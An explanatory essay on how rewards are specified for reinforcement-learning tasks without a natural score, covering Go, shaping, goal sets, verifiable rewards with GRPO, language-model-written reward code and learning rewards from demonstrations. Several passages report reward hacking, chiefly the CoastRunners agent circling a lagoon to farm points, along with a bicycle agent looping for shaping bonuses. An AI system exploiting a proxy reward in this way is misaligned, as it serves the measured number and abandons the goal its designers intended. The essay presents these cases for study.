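# Specifying rewards for tasks that have no win or loss

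## What a game supplies and an instruction leaves out

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. Somebody has to decide where the reward comes from. In a game this is easy because the rules already determine who won, but most of what people ask for has no such rules. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "Build an L-like shape from red blocks". A child can follow this instruction, but it comes with no rule for scoring the result. Researchers disagree about what should supply the reward in such tasks.

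### States, actions and returns

The standard vocabulary comes from *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook (2018). At each time step the agent observes a state and picks an action, and one step later it receives a reward and enters a new state. In the board game Go, the state is the position on the board, and an action is placing a stone or passing. The agent chooses actions using its policy, which assigns a probability to each available action in each state. Training adjusts the policy. The reward function assigns a number to what the agent does or brings about. For Go, the natural reward function gives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 at every move before the end. One complete game is an episode.

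Training aims at the total of the rewards and usually gives later ones less weight. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards still to come, the discounted return is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a win that arrives 100 steps from now is worth 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.37, so the agent has a reason to hurry. With γ = 1, which is safe when every episode ends, a win counts as 1 whenever it comes. Go under the usual modern scoring has no draws, so a policy that wins with probability p then has an expected return of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Raising the return and raising the chance of winning are the same thing.

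This approach rests on what Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, that any goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Even if the hypothesis is true, it leaves open how to find the right reward for a given purpose.

### What the rules of a game supply

A game's rules let a program compute the result without human judgment. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. When a game ended, code applied the rules to the final position and returned −1, 0 or +1. The Go version played 21 million training games in 34 hours, or roughly 170 a second, far more than any panel of human referees could judge.

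Every ending of a game also has a result, although AlphaZero's designers had to arrange this for games that ran too long to be useful. They cut these games off and counted unfinished chess and shogi games as draws. For Go, they used the Tromp-Taylor rules, a compact formal version of the game's rules that lets a program score any position.

Rewarding a Go program for winning is close to rewarding what its designer wants. Rewards for intermediate goals can easily spoil this match. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for taking pieces or controlling the centre, since it might then find a way to take pieces even when doing so loses the game. They advise using the reward to communicate what one wants achieved and leaving the "how" to the agent.

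Finally, the reward for a win does not depend on how the win came about, so winning by half a point earns as much as winning by forty. Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022), in *Leela Zero Score*, point out that Go programs of the AlphaGo family play needlessly weak moves at the end of games they are winning, because they value all winning positions equally. The team instead trained a program on a small 9×9 board with the final margin in points, a number between −81 and 81, as its target. A new version of the network replaced the old one only if it won at least 55% of 400 games between the two, so the selection still favoured winning. The program played coherently but was weaker. It lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur, several of them from positions of clear advantage. In balanced positions it repeatedly pursued more points when a narrow win was available, and lost.

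This was one training run on a small board, and it does not prove that margins are a hopeless target. But the margin comes from the same rules as the win and can be scored just as automatically, for just as many endings. Even in Go, then, someone had to choose which number to maximise, and that choice affected how the trained program played.

### Game worlds that give the goal away

Besides its rules, a game provides a world that often shows the player what to do, even without a reward. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 48 Atari video games without showing them the score. The only reward was for "curiosity", and an agent received more of it the worse its own model predicted what would happen next. Depending on how the model encoded the screen, these agents collected more points than random play in 70 to 75% of the games.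 Random play is a weak baseline, and the agents scored below it in a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey. In some others, they scored about as well as agents trained on the points themselves.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Each brick that disappears leaves a more complicated pattern, which is harder to predict, while losing the last life brings back the original wall, which the agent has seen thousands of times. An agent that seeks surprise therefore keeps the ball in play and scores points as a result. Burda and colleagues removed the signal that an episode ends when the player dies, because that signal reveals a lot about how to play. With it, a constant reward of +1 for every step alive is enough to get a high score in Breakout. Even without the signal, the return to a familiar and boring start was enough to make the agent avoid dying.

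Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, studied a method in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell an expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for passing as the expert. If D is the discriminator's output, the reward at each step is −log(1 − D). In one test on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they left the discriminator untrained and fixed D at 0.5, so the reward was log 2, about 0.69, at every step, whatever the robot did. The agent had no demonstrations, and its reward did not distinguish good hopping from bad, but it still reached a score of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's. Hopper's episodes last as long as the robot stays upright, so a constant positive reward adds up to more the longer it does.

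The same formula did badly on tasks that should be finished quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues gave a simulated robot arm the task of reaching a block, or pushing one block against another, as quickly as possible. This time the discriminator learned from 600 human demonstrations, but the agent failed completely. Finishing the task ended the flow of positive reward, so the agent earned more by delaying. The failure went away once the method also learned a reward for the state after the end. The agent's score on Hopper, a third of expert performance, therefore came largely from how Hopper's episodes end and not at all from the reward's content.

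In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) conclude from the Atari and Hopper results that a high score in such an environment is poor evidence that a method has learned what people want, since the environment itself may have led the method to the right behavior. This is partly why they set their contest in the open-ended building game Minecraft. The conclusion seems right, and it is a reason not to read too much into success at games generally.

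### A score that misled

A game's score can also reward the wrong behavior. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent the company trained on CoastRunners, a boat race. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would reflect good racing. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players without needing to finish.

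DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, meaning a reward for intermediate steps that is supposed to make the final goal easier to learn. Shaping can change which policy is best, and it did here because a lap of the course passes each target only once, while an agent that stays in the lagoon can keep earning reward until the episode ends.

Like the result of a Go game, the CoastRunners score was automatic and defined for everything the boat could do. It lacked only a close enough match to what the designers wanted. The proxy reward is the reward used in training, here the game's score. The intended reward would score outcomes exactly as the person wants, and usually nobody has written it down. OpenAI blames the general habit of falling back on "imperfect but easily measured proxies" where the real aim is hard to capture. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while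 failing to achieve, or harming, what the designer intended.

Shah and colleagues see a more basic fault in how training treats the reward function, which is as the definition of the best behaviour in every situation, including ones its designer never imagined. The reward in OpenAI's boat-racing game favoured circling in the lagoon, though no one there had considered that behaviour and chosen it. It would be more sensible to treat the reward function as evidence, possibly flawed, of what the designer wants.

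### The L-shape and its goal set

The block-building instruction has no score, not even a misleading one. Bahdanau and colleagues illustrate it with four pictures of finished boards, all of them correct. The position and orientation of the red L differ from picture to picture, as do the positions of some blue blocks.

Write c for the instruction and s for the final state, i.e. the board as the agent leaves it. The goal set G(c) is the set of all final states that truly satisfy c. The ideal reward then takes one line:

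R*(c, s) = 1 if s is in G(c), and 0 otherwise.

This is the intended reward for an instruction that concerns only the outcome. (Some tasks also concern how the outcome is reached. Sutton and Barto suggest small penalties for a robot arm's jerky movements, which can't be detected from the final state.) The difficulty is in determining G(c), which Bahdanau and colleagues note is typically unknown. Computing R* requires an interpreter, a program that can tell whether any board satisfies any permitted instruction. They think such a program is feasible for instructions like the L-shape, though usually onerous to build. For the full range of natural language, which can be ambiguous and incomplete, they think it would require solving fundamental problems of language understanding.

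Listing every member of G(c) is also impractical. The team's building experiments used a 5×5 board and nine arrangement words such as "square", "line" and "snake" ("L-like" was not among them). Instructions could also name a colour, which made 36 instructions with about 390 million goal states in total, by the team's count. The researchers believed that writing a reward function for this task was possible in theory, but they did not write one and judged the agent's finished boards by eye.

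The L example shows where such numbers come from. Suppose a 5×5 board holds four red blocks and four blue ones, and an L is three red blocks in a row with a fourth beside one end, making a corner. Counting mirror images, the L has 8 orientations, and each fits on the board in 12 places, so there are 96 correct Ls. The blue blocks can occupy any four of the remaining 21 cells, in 5,985 ways. G(c) therefore has 96 × 5,985 = 574,560 members, not counting the agent's possible positions. This example already presents four difficulties.

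An instruction is ambiguous when it is unclear which goal set the person means. If a J, the mirror image of an L, is not "L-like", G(c) loses half its shapes and shrinks to 287,280. It is also unclear whether an L-like shape can have arms of equal length or a gap. Plainer words can be ambiguous too. For a different task, Bahdanau and colleagues had to define "above", including whether a block in the top right corner is above one in the bottom left. They decided, arbitrarily by their own account, to count only the cell immediately above.

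An instruction can have several valid solutions even after its meaning is fixed. Once the person has said that mirror images are fine, 96 Ls satisfy the request, and a faithful reward gives them all the same score. Comparing the board with a single stored picture of an L would reject 95 of them. Go also has a huge number of winning positions, but its rules are enough to identify each one.

The blue blocks are an irrelevant feature, a detail that should not affect the reward. Rearranging them never moves a board into or out of the goal set G(c). They can still get in the agent's way, but that is a problem for the policy. They become a problem for the reward when someone tries to infer it from examples. If the blue blocks lie along the left edge in every picture of a correct L, "blue blocks on the left" fits the pictures as well as "red blocks in an L" does.

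Misspecification is a difference between the proxy reward and the intended one. Suppose the task is to build an L from red blocks, and a programmer writes a check for three red blocks in a row with a fourth touching the row. The check accepts every L, but it also accepts a T and a straight line of four. These are false positives, because the check rewards a failure. A stricter check that recognises only an upright L produces false negatives, because it withholds reward from some successes. Misspecification and ambiguity are easily confused, and they need different remedies. A short conversation could settle whether a J counts as an L, but the programmer could still write the check that accepts a T.

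### Four views of where the reward should come from

One view is that a person, or a program acting on their behalf, should write the reward as code that tests the outcome, much as the rules of Go do, and should focus on making the test good.

Another view is that a network should learn the reward from people's examples, or from their comparisons of one attempt with another, because people recognise a correct result far more easily than they define it.

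A more recent view is that a model already trained on large amounts of text and images can look at the result and judge whether it matches the instruction. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) argue for this in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* on the ground that success at a goal such as building a house is hard to express in code.

On the remaining view, the agent should treat whatever the user says or does as evidence about a goal that stays uncertain. The two refine that goal as they work, instead of settling on one reward beforehand.

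## The case for writing the reward as a program

Ordinary code determined who had won each AlphaZero game. People who favor writing the reward as a program want to do the same for other tasks, by writing a function that takes the final state, or a record of what the agent did, and returns a number.

When a reward is written as a program, anyone who reads code can find out before training begins why an outcome would score 0. Checking a small board takes almost no time, so an agent can practise millions of times. The same board gets the same score throughout training, so a rising average reflects a change in the agent and not in the standard. Persuasive writing also has no effect on the score. If the right answer is 408, a confident, well-written argument for 418 may impress a human marker, but a program that compares the two numbers will still mark it wrong.

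These virtues make a program a dependable measure, but not necessarily of the right thing. Training can then produce an agent that scores well without doing the intended task, as it did with the boat in CoastRunners.

### Consequences instead of opinions

Silver and Sutton (2025) make a more ambitious argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They observe that rewards for language models usually rest on "human prejudgement", in which an expert judges a proposed action before anyone has seen its consequences. In their view, this limits the agent, which cannot discover a better strategy if the raters fail to appreciate it. They want grounded rewards instead, which come from the environment and measure the action's effects. A language tutor's reward could come from its pupil's exam results, and a materials-design agent's from measurements of tensile strength.

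The main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated a hundred million more, too many for any panel of mathematicians to mark, by working with a formal proving system, which is software that checks proofs mechanically.

A grounded reward can still come from people. According to Silver and Sutton, someone who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty supplies a grounded reward, while an expert who only reads the recipe does not. The reward also doesn't have to be written by hand. They suggest that a neural network could choose and combine the signals to suit the user's goal, so that "improve my fitness" becomes a function of heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's satisfaction would then correct the mixture over time.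 They think this would often let people repair a misaligned reward bit by bit, though they don't guarantee perfect alignment.

So the argument supports only part of the case for programs. It is a reason to measure results rather than ask for opinions, but it doesn't settle who decides that heart rate, sleep and steps together measure fitness. The ceiling is also a problem mainly when people judge plans. A person who sees a red L on a finished board is judging a result, and an agent could make that L in a way the person would never have thought of.

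The researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, starts from the fact that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and he predicts that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. He lists five properties that help:

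- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- a check takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the result of the check tracks real quality closely;
- the score can rank solutions and not just pass or fail them.

Once the person has said whether a J counts, the L-shape meets every criterion on this list except ranking, and Wei points out that averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples gives a graded score. People can also make a task easier to check by preparing beforehand. Reading code for errors is tedious, but a good set of test cases, once written, can check any number of attempts.

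Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, as he says, a benchmark that is hard to verify is unlikely to become popular, so there are few well-known tests on which the law could have failed. But he gives a plausible mechanism, which is that quick and accurate checks allow more rounds of learning, with more information in each. His contrasting example is a new diet, which is quick to propose but takes years to evaluate.

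### Interpreters for small languages

The early way to reward an agent for following instructions was to write an interpreter for the whole instruction language. Bahdanau and colleagues did this for one of their tasks, in which the agent moves coloured shapes around a grid. A formal grammar generates the instructions, and one of them reads

NorthFrom(Color('red', Shape('circle', SCENE)), Color('blue', Shape('square', SCENE)))

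or, in English, "put a red circle above a blue square". A program can work through this from the inside outwards. It finds all the circles in the scene and keeps the red ones, then finds all the squares and keeps the blue ones. Finally it looks for a red circle in the cell immediately above a blue square, and returns 1 if there is one and 0 if not.

A programmed reward is attractive because the programmer writes a rule for each word rather than for each instruction. Five spatial relations, with blocks named by colour, shape or both, were enough to produce 990 instructions. An agent that learned from this reward, with some extra training in predicting when reward would come, succeeded in 99.9% of episodes.

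The drawback is that the programmer has to put the entire meaning of the language into code before training starts, and the code has to handle even states nobody anticipated. "Red" is easy in a simulator that stores the colour of each block, but the programmer also has to choose a distance for "near", a comparison for "big", and a definition of "tidy". These definitions can only use information the program can look up. A simulator keeps a list of its blocks and their positions, while a camera in a real kitchen supplies only pixels.

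Researchers mostly dealt with this by restricting the language. Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019) found in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* that most work in the area used synthetic language, which a computer generates from a small vocabulary and simple templates. They added that instruction following could not be used more widely without an automatic way to tell whether the agent had followed the instruction.

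### Sparse rewards and shaping

Even a perfect interpreter can be hard to learn from. It returns 0 for every board that doesn't satisfy the instruction, so an agent that starts by moving at random may almost never receive a 1, a problem researchers call sparse reward.

The obvious remedy is a shaping reward for progress, with the risk already seen in CoastRunners. In the standard cautionary tale, an agent learning to ride a bicycle towards a goal received a bonus for getting closer, and it learned to ride in circles and collect the bonus repeatedly. Ng, Harada and Russell found a safe form of bonus in 1999. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number for each state that estimates how promising the state is. A step from state s to state s′ then earns, on top of the task's own reward,

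F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount rate. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, give a short proof that this leaves the best policy unchanged. Over an episode, the bonuses add up to F₁ + γF₂ + γ²F₃ and so on. Each step adds the discounted potential of the state it enters, and the next step subtracts exactly the same amount. Everything cancels except the first and last terms. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the total is −Φ(start), whatever the agent did in between. Every policy's expected return goes up or down by the same constant, so their ranking stays as it was.

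Suppose an agent starts three steps from the goal in a corridor and earns 1 for arriving. Let γ = 0.9, and let Φ be minus the number of steps remaining, so that it rises from −3 at the start to 0 at the goal. The first step forward earns a bonus of 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2, the second 1.1 and the third 1. After discounting, these add up to 1.2 + 0.99 + 0.81 = 3. If the agent instead steps back from the second cell to the first, that step earns 0.9 × (−3) + 2 = −0.7, or −0.63 after discounting, so going forward and back gains 1.2 − 0.63 = 0.57. But the walk to the goal now starts two steps later, so its bonuses are worth 2.43 instead of 3, a loss of exactly 0.57. A naive bonus, by contrast, pays 1 for each step closer and nothing for a step away.

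| Behaviour | Task reward only | With potential-based bonus | With naive bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 0.81 | 3.81 | 3.52 |
| One step forward, one back, then to the goal | 0.66 | 3.66 | 3.85 |
| Back and forth for ever | 0 | 3.00 | 5.26 |

The potential-based bonus adds exactly 3 to every row. The naive bonus reverses the order and makes it best never to arrive.

The theorem guarantees that even an inaccurate Φ does not change which policies are best. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to obtain the potential with help from a vision language model. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other form of bonus has this guarantee unless the designer knows more about how the environment works.

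Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best policy, but not to help an agent learn it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents to cross a small grid through a single gap in a wall or in a line of lava. All 20 runs with a naive bonus failed, and their agents moved in loops in almost every test. On the lava task, agents without any bonus had a final success rate of 76%. A potential based on the shortest path around the lava raised this to 93%. One based on straight-line distance gave 61%, with no clear difference in learning speed compared with no bonus. The straight-line bonus also more than doubled early deaths, from 23% of training episodes to 53%. Falling into lava ends the episode and resets a negative potential to zero, which adds a positive reward on that step. The agent gains nothing from this over the whole episode, but it takes a while to learn that.

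A more important limit here is that shaping preserves the best policy for the designer's original reward. If the underlying check accepts a T as an L, a well-shaped reward will make the agent learn to build Ts sooner.

### Instructions as hints

Instructions can supply the potential. Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an explorer climbs ladders and avoids skulls. They cut recordings of human play into three-second clips and paid people online to describe each clip as if instructing a friend. After filtering, they had 6,870 descriptions. They then trained a network to tell whether a description matched a stretch of play. Its only input about the play was the share of time the player had spent on each of the game's 18 actions, not the screen images.

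During training, the network compared the agent's actions so far with an instruction such as "Jump over the skull while going to the left". The potential was the probability that the two were related minus the probability that they were not, and the agent earned the potential-based bonus from each change in the potential. Across 15 tasks, agents with the bonus completed an average of 1,529 episodes in 500,000 steps, compared with 903 without it. The bonus significantly sped up learning in 11 tasks and slowed it in one. The slowdown involved the word "jump", which was hard for the network to connect to an action, probably because players tend to jump while moving left or right.

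Each task also had a programmed reward of 1 for reaching a fixed spot. The instruction guided the agent's search, but the program still defined success, so misunderstanding a sentence could not change the goal. However, a description of one route can steer an agent away from others that are just as good.

### Verifiable rewards for language models

Programmed rewards became prominent in training language models after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of one), and an episode is a complete answer. A verifiable reward comes from a fixed check on that answer. In the mathematics tasks described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model has to put its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a program can compare it with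 the known solution. For programming tasks, a computer runs the model's code against unit tests, short programs that each test one piece of behaviour. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, reports similar checks for images. If the task is to locate an object, for example, the reward can depend on how much the rectangle the model draws around it overlaps the correct one.

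None of these checks requires a program that can interpret the question. An interpreter has to cover a whole language, but an answer key covers only one problem, whose meaning a person or another program has already worked out. A programmed reward can therefore work for questions in ordinary English, because the check is prepared beforehand, as Wei advises. The effort goes into collecting many questions with reliable answers. The checks must also be written carefully, because a crude comparison may reject 0.5 when the key has 1/2.

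DeepSeek's team added a second reward, with equal weight, for placing the reasoning between designated tags. They chose not to use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had observed that these models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. Their experience supports the view that programs are harder to exploit. But according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a later phase of R1's training added model-based rewards for helpfulness and safety, which had no answer key.

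A reward of 1 or 0 for a long answer is about as sparse as a reward can be. DeepSeek's training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes use of it by comparing several answers to the same question. Older methods train a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without one, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the aim as reducing the cost of training. For each answer i in the group, GRPO computes an advantage:

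Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the question is 17 × 24 and the model produces four answers: 408, 398, 418 and 384. Only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The squared distance from the mean is 0.5625 for the right answer and 0.0625 for each wrong one. Dividing their sum by four, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does in its definition, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.433. The right answer therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

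Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. Training makes the tokens of the first answer more likely and those of the other three less likely. A cap limits how much each update can gain from changing a token's probability, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting far from a reference version of itself.

If two of the four answers were right, the advantages would be +1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones. If all four were right or all four were wrong, every reward would equal the mean, and the model would learn nothing about correctness from that group. GRPO therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. A model trained on vast amounts of human text often does, unlike an agent pressing buttons at random in Montezuma's Revenge.

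Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages larger when nearly all the answers in a group earn the same reward, because the deviation is then small. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a proposal to drop the division for this reason, which would cut the 1.73 above to 0.75. But rare successes on hard questions would then count for less, and those may be the most useful ones to learn from.

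### Language models that write the reward

A robot that has to clear a table can't be graded against an answer key, so it needs a reward function for its behaviour. Writing one by hand is slow, and since language models can write code, researchers have also used them to write reward functions.

Eureka (2023) was an influential early attempt to have a language model write rewards as code. Eureka gave the model a description of the task and parts of the simulator's source code, then improved the resulting reward functions by evolutionary search, keeping and varying the better ones. It judged them by a separate score for how well the trained agent did. That score defined success, and the search was for a reward that was easy to learn from.

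In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) wanted code that also captures how a person would like the task done. In one of their simulated kitchens, an agent carries apples and eggs to a sink. The user asks it to alternate between the two and to keep away from a stool when fetching or delivering an egg. A reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot express the request to alternate if the state does not record what the agent delivered last.

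The researchers therefore split the reward in two. A high-level function scores the choice of the next subtask, given the previous one and the current state. A low-level function scores each movement, given the subtask in progress. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote eight candidates at a time from the user's description and some of the simulator's code. The system discarded code that would not run, trained agents on the rest, and kept those that still completed the task. It added the generated reward to the one already programmed for the task.

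Qian and colleagues compared two-level rewards with single reward functions that the same model wrote from the same requests. Among the rewards whose agents completed the task, they counted how many led to the best possible score on both the task and the user's requests. In the apples-and-eggs kitchen, the share was 62.5% for two-level rewards and zero for single ones. It was 69% against 12.5% in a simulated rescue mission, and 93% against 10% in a salad-making game. They generated only 24 candidates for each condition, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gaps are large. Thirty people who watched videos without knowing the method also rated the salad-makers' chopping order on a scale of 1 to 5, giving an average of 4.47 for two-level rewards and 1.70 for single ones.

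A designer could get part of this advantage more simply by adding the last delivered item to the state, but the salad game suggests that this would not capture all of it. A single function could in principle have expressed the request in that game, but only one candidate succeeded, because the code had to work out from coordinates whether the agent was chopping an onion.

The study also shows the benefit of a reward that people can read. Agents with single rewards kept walking close to the stool, and the researchers could see from the code that this was because the penalty applied only when an agent picked up or put down an egg. The same fault would have been much harder to diagnose in a neural network.

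### A house in the style of the village

Every request in that study had an exact test, which the researchers wrote themselves to grade the agents. The main objection to programmed rewards is that many requests have no such test. Suppose someone playing Minecraft asks for "a house in the style of the village". The game stores the type and position of every block, so the program would have full information about the house, but it would still need a definition of style. The request fails the first item on Wei's list because two villagers might disagree about the same house. A language model could write the program faster than a person, but it would not have the definition either.

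Defenders of programs can reply that hard tasks split into parts that are easy to check. For a new house, walls must enclose a space, a roof must cover it, and there must be a door. Most of the blocks should be of types found in the neighbouring houses, the height should fall within the neighbours' range, and no existing house should lose a block. Each check takes a few lines of code, and together they rule out a dirt hut, a castle, and a house made from walls taken from another. Qian and colleagues' results partly support this reply, because their language model wrote better rewards when it could work on a task in pieces.

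The reply works for much of the request, but a plain wooden box of the right height, with its door in the roof, passes every check on the list. The designer can add a rule about doors, then one about windows, each after noticing a new kind of bad house. A good house can also fail the rule about materials because its builder used a local stone that no neighbour had thought of. Splitting the task reduces what the program leaves unscored, and for an L-shape or a sum it can leave nothing unscored. For the village house, the program still doesn't score whether the building looks as if it belongs there. Most people could judge that at a glance, but few could write code to do it.

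## The case for learning the reward from human examples and comparisons

Someone who cannot define a village's style can still point to good houses, build one, or watch two attempts and choose the better one. A network called a reward model can learn to predict these examples and choices, then supply the reward while the agent trains.

In their proposal for the Minecraft contest, Shah and colleagues apply the same reasoning beyond games. Whether a summary is good depends on which details matter, and those differ from article to article. Lawmakers who want AI systems to be "fair" have a similar problem, because nobody knows how to turn the word into a formula. A law could instead require developers to train a system to match what a reasonable person would call fair. Shah and colleagues admit that reasonable people may disagree, in which case the system would match only some particular person's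 judgement.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

An early version of the idea appears in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which sets out the problem of recovering a reward function from demonstrations of optimal behaviour. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and looks for good behaviour. The recovered reward is meant to carry over to new situations better than a list of actions would. For example, a taxi driver's dislike of left turns and narrow streets still applies in another part of town, where the same sequence of turns would be useless.

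The main difficulty is that the same behaviour fits many rewards. Suppose someone walks straight to the goal in the three-step corridor from the discussion of shaping. A reward of 1 for arriving fits the walk, and so does a reward of 2. So does a reward of 1 plus the potential-based bonus, because that bonus never changes which policy is best. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits, since every policy is then equally good. Watching the same walk more times would not rule out any of these rewards. In general, infinitely many reward functions could explain an expert's behaviour, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes.

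Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward that separates the observed behaviour as sharply as possible from the alternatives. Methods of this kind have trouble with demonstrators who make mistakes, because there may be no reward that makes an imperfect route clearly the best one. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treated behaviour as partly random. Where actions have predictable results, their model gives each trajectory, meaning a whole sequence of states and actions, the probability

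p(trajectory) = exp(reward of the trajectory) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(reward) over all possible trajectories and makes the probabilities add up to 1. If a driver has three routes with total rewards of −10, −11 and −12, the model gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The best route is the most likely, but the driver can take a worse one now and then without contradicting the model.

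Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution spreads over its options. Ziebart and colleagues describe each route by its features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and require the model's routes to have the same average features as the real ones. Many distributions meet this requirement, so they choose the one with the highest entropy because it adds no preferences beyond what the data support. This choice leads to the formula, in which the reward is a weighted sum of the features. If drivers make two left turns per trip on average and the model's routes make three, learning lowers the weight on left turns.

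The team tested the method on location records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road map had more than 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route. The model learned from a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the other routes from their start and destination. Its prediction matched at least 90% of the distance driven in 53% of those trips, compared with 43% for predicting the fastest route and 47% for a method that separates the observed routes from the alternatives. So the drivers' choices revealed preferences beyond speed, and a program could learn them without anyone listing them.

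The formula picks one explanation out of many, and it may not be the true one. If the drivers' real reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, then matching their average features on the same roads earns as much reward as they do, whatever the weights. The ambiguity matters when conditions change. Drivers may avoid a street because it is slow or because it is bumpy, and if it has always been both, their routes cannot show which, however many are collected. Once the city resurfaces the street, the best route depends on which reason was the real one. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that if demonstrators choose partly at random in a similar way, their behaviour in sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant.

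### Learning from pictures of the finished result

Bahdanau and colleagues wanted a single reward model for a whole set of instructions, and they wanted to learn it from finished results alone. Their method is called AGILE, for Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples. Like the method that Kostrikov and colleagues studied, it uses a discriminator. But this discriminator sees only an instruction and one state, and none of the agent's actions, so it can judge what the agent has achieved but not how. Training repeats four steps:

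1. The agent receives an instruction c and acts for 30 steps. The program stores each board s along the way, together with c.
2. The discriminator D learns to tell correct pairs of instruction and goal state, which come from a fixed set of examples, from the agent's own pairs. It treats all of the agent's pairs as failures.
3. The agent earns a reward of 1 at every step where D(c, s) is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.
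4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more of this reward.

At first nearly everything the agent produces is a failure, but this changes as it improves. Suppose the agent puts a red circle above a blue square after 10 of its 30 steps and then leaves the board alone. Twenty of the 30 stored boards are now correct, but the discriminator still learns to reject them. This makes the reward less accurate, so the agent trained on it gets worse.

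To fix this, the team ranked the stored boards by the discriminator's output and discarded those with the highest scores, since these may well be successes. The best runs kept only the lowest-scoring 25% as failures. In the example, that is seven or eight boards, and a good discriminator would pick all of them from the ten unfinished ones. When the team kept a larger share, training started faster, but performance began to decline after 100 to 200 million steps. Discarding the high-scoring boards also removes near misses, such as a circle one cell too far to the left, which would have been very informative failures. The researchers therefore recommend tuning the share for each task.

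AGILE succeeded in 99.5% of episodes on the relations task, which has 990 instructions, including the one about the circle and the square. The best agent with the programmed reward succeeded in 99.9%. AGILE even learned more easily than an agent that had the programmed reward but no extra training in predicting it. Bahdanau and colleagues suspect that the reward model's early mistakes helped. During the first 20 million steps, 20 to 50% of its rewards were false positives, while false negatives stayed below 3%. The false positives would have made the reward less sparse early in training.

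The team also gave the reward model no examples for a tenth of the instructions. The agent did as well on these as on the rest, which means that the model had learned what the words meant and had not just memorized whole instructions. In most experiments the network's structure followed the grammar of each instruction, but a version that read the instruction as a plain string of symbols still reached 97.5%.

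AGILE's agent succeeded 60% of the time with 8,000 examples and needed more than 100,000 to reach its best performance. For the arrangements task, the team wrote a program to generate the examples. A person who labelled one picture every ten seconds would need about 280 hours to produce 100,000. The experiments therefore show that examples can replace a programmed reward, but are weaker evidence that people could supply enough examples.

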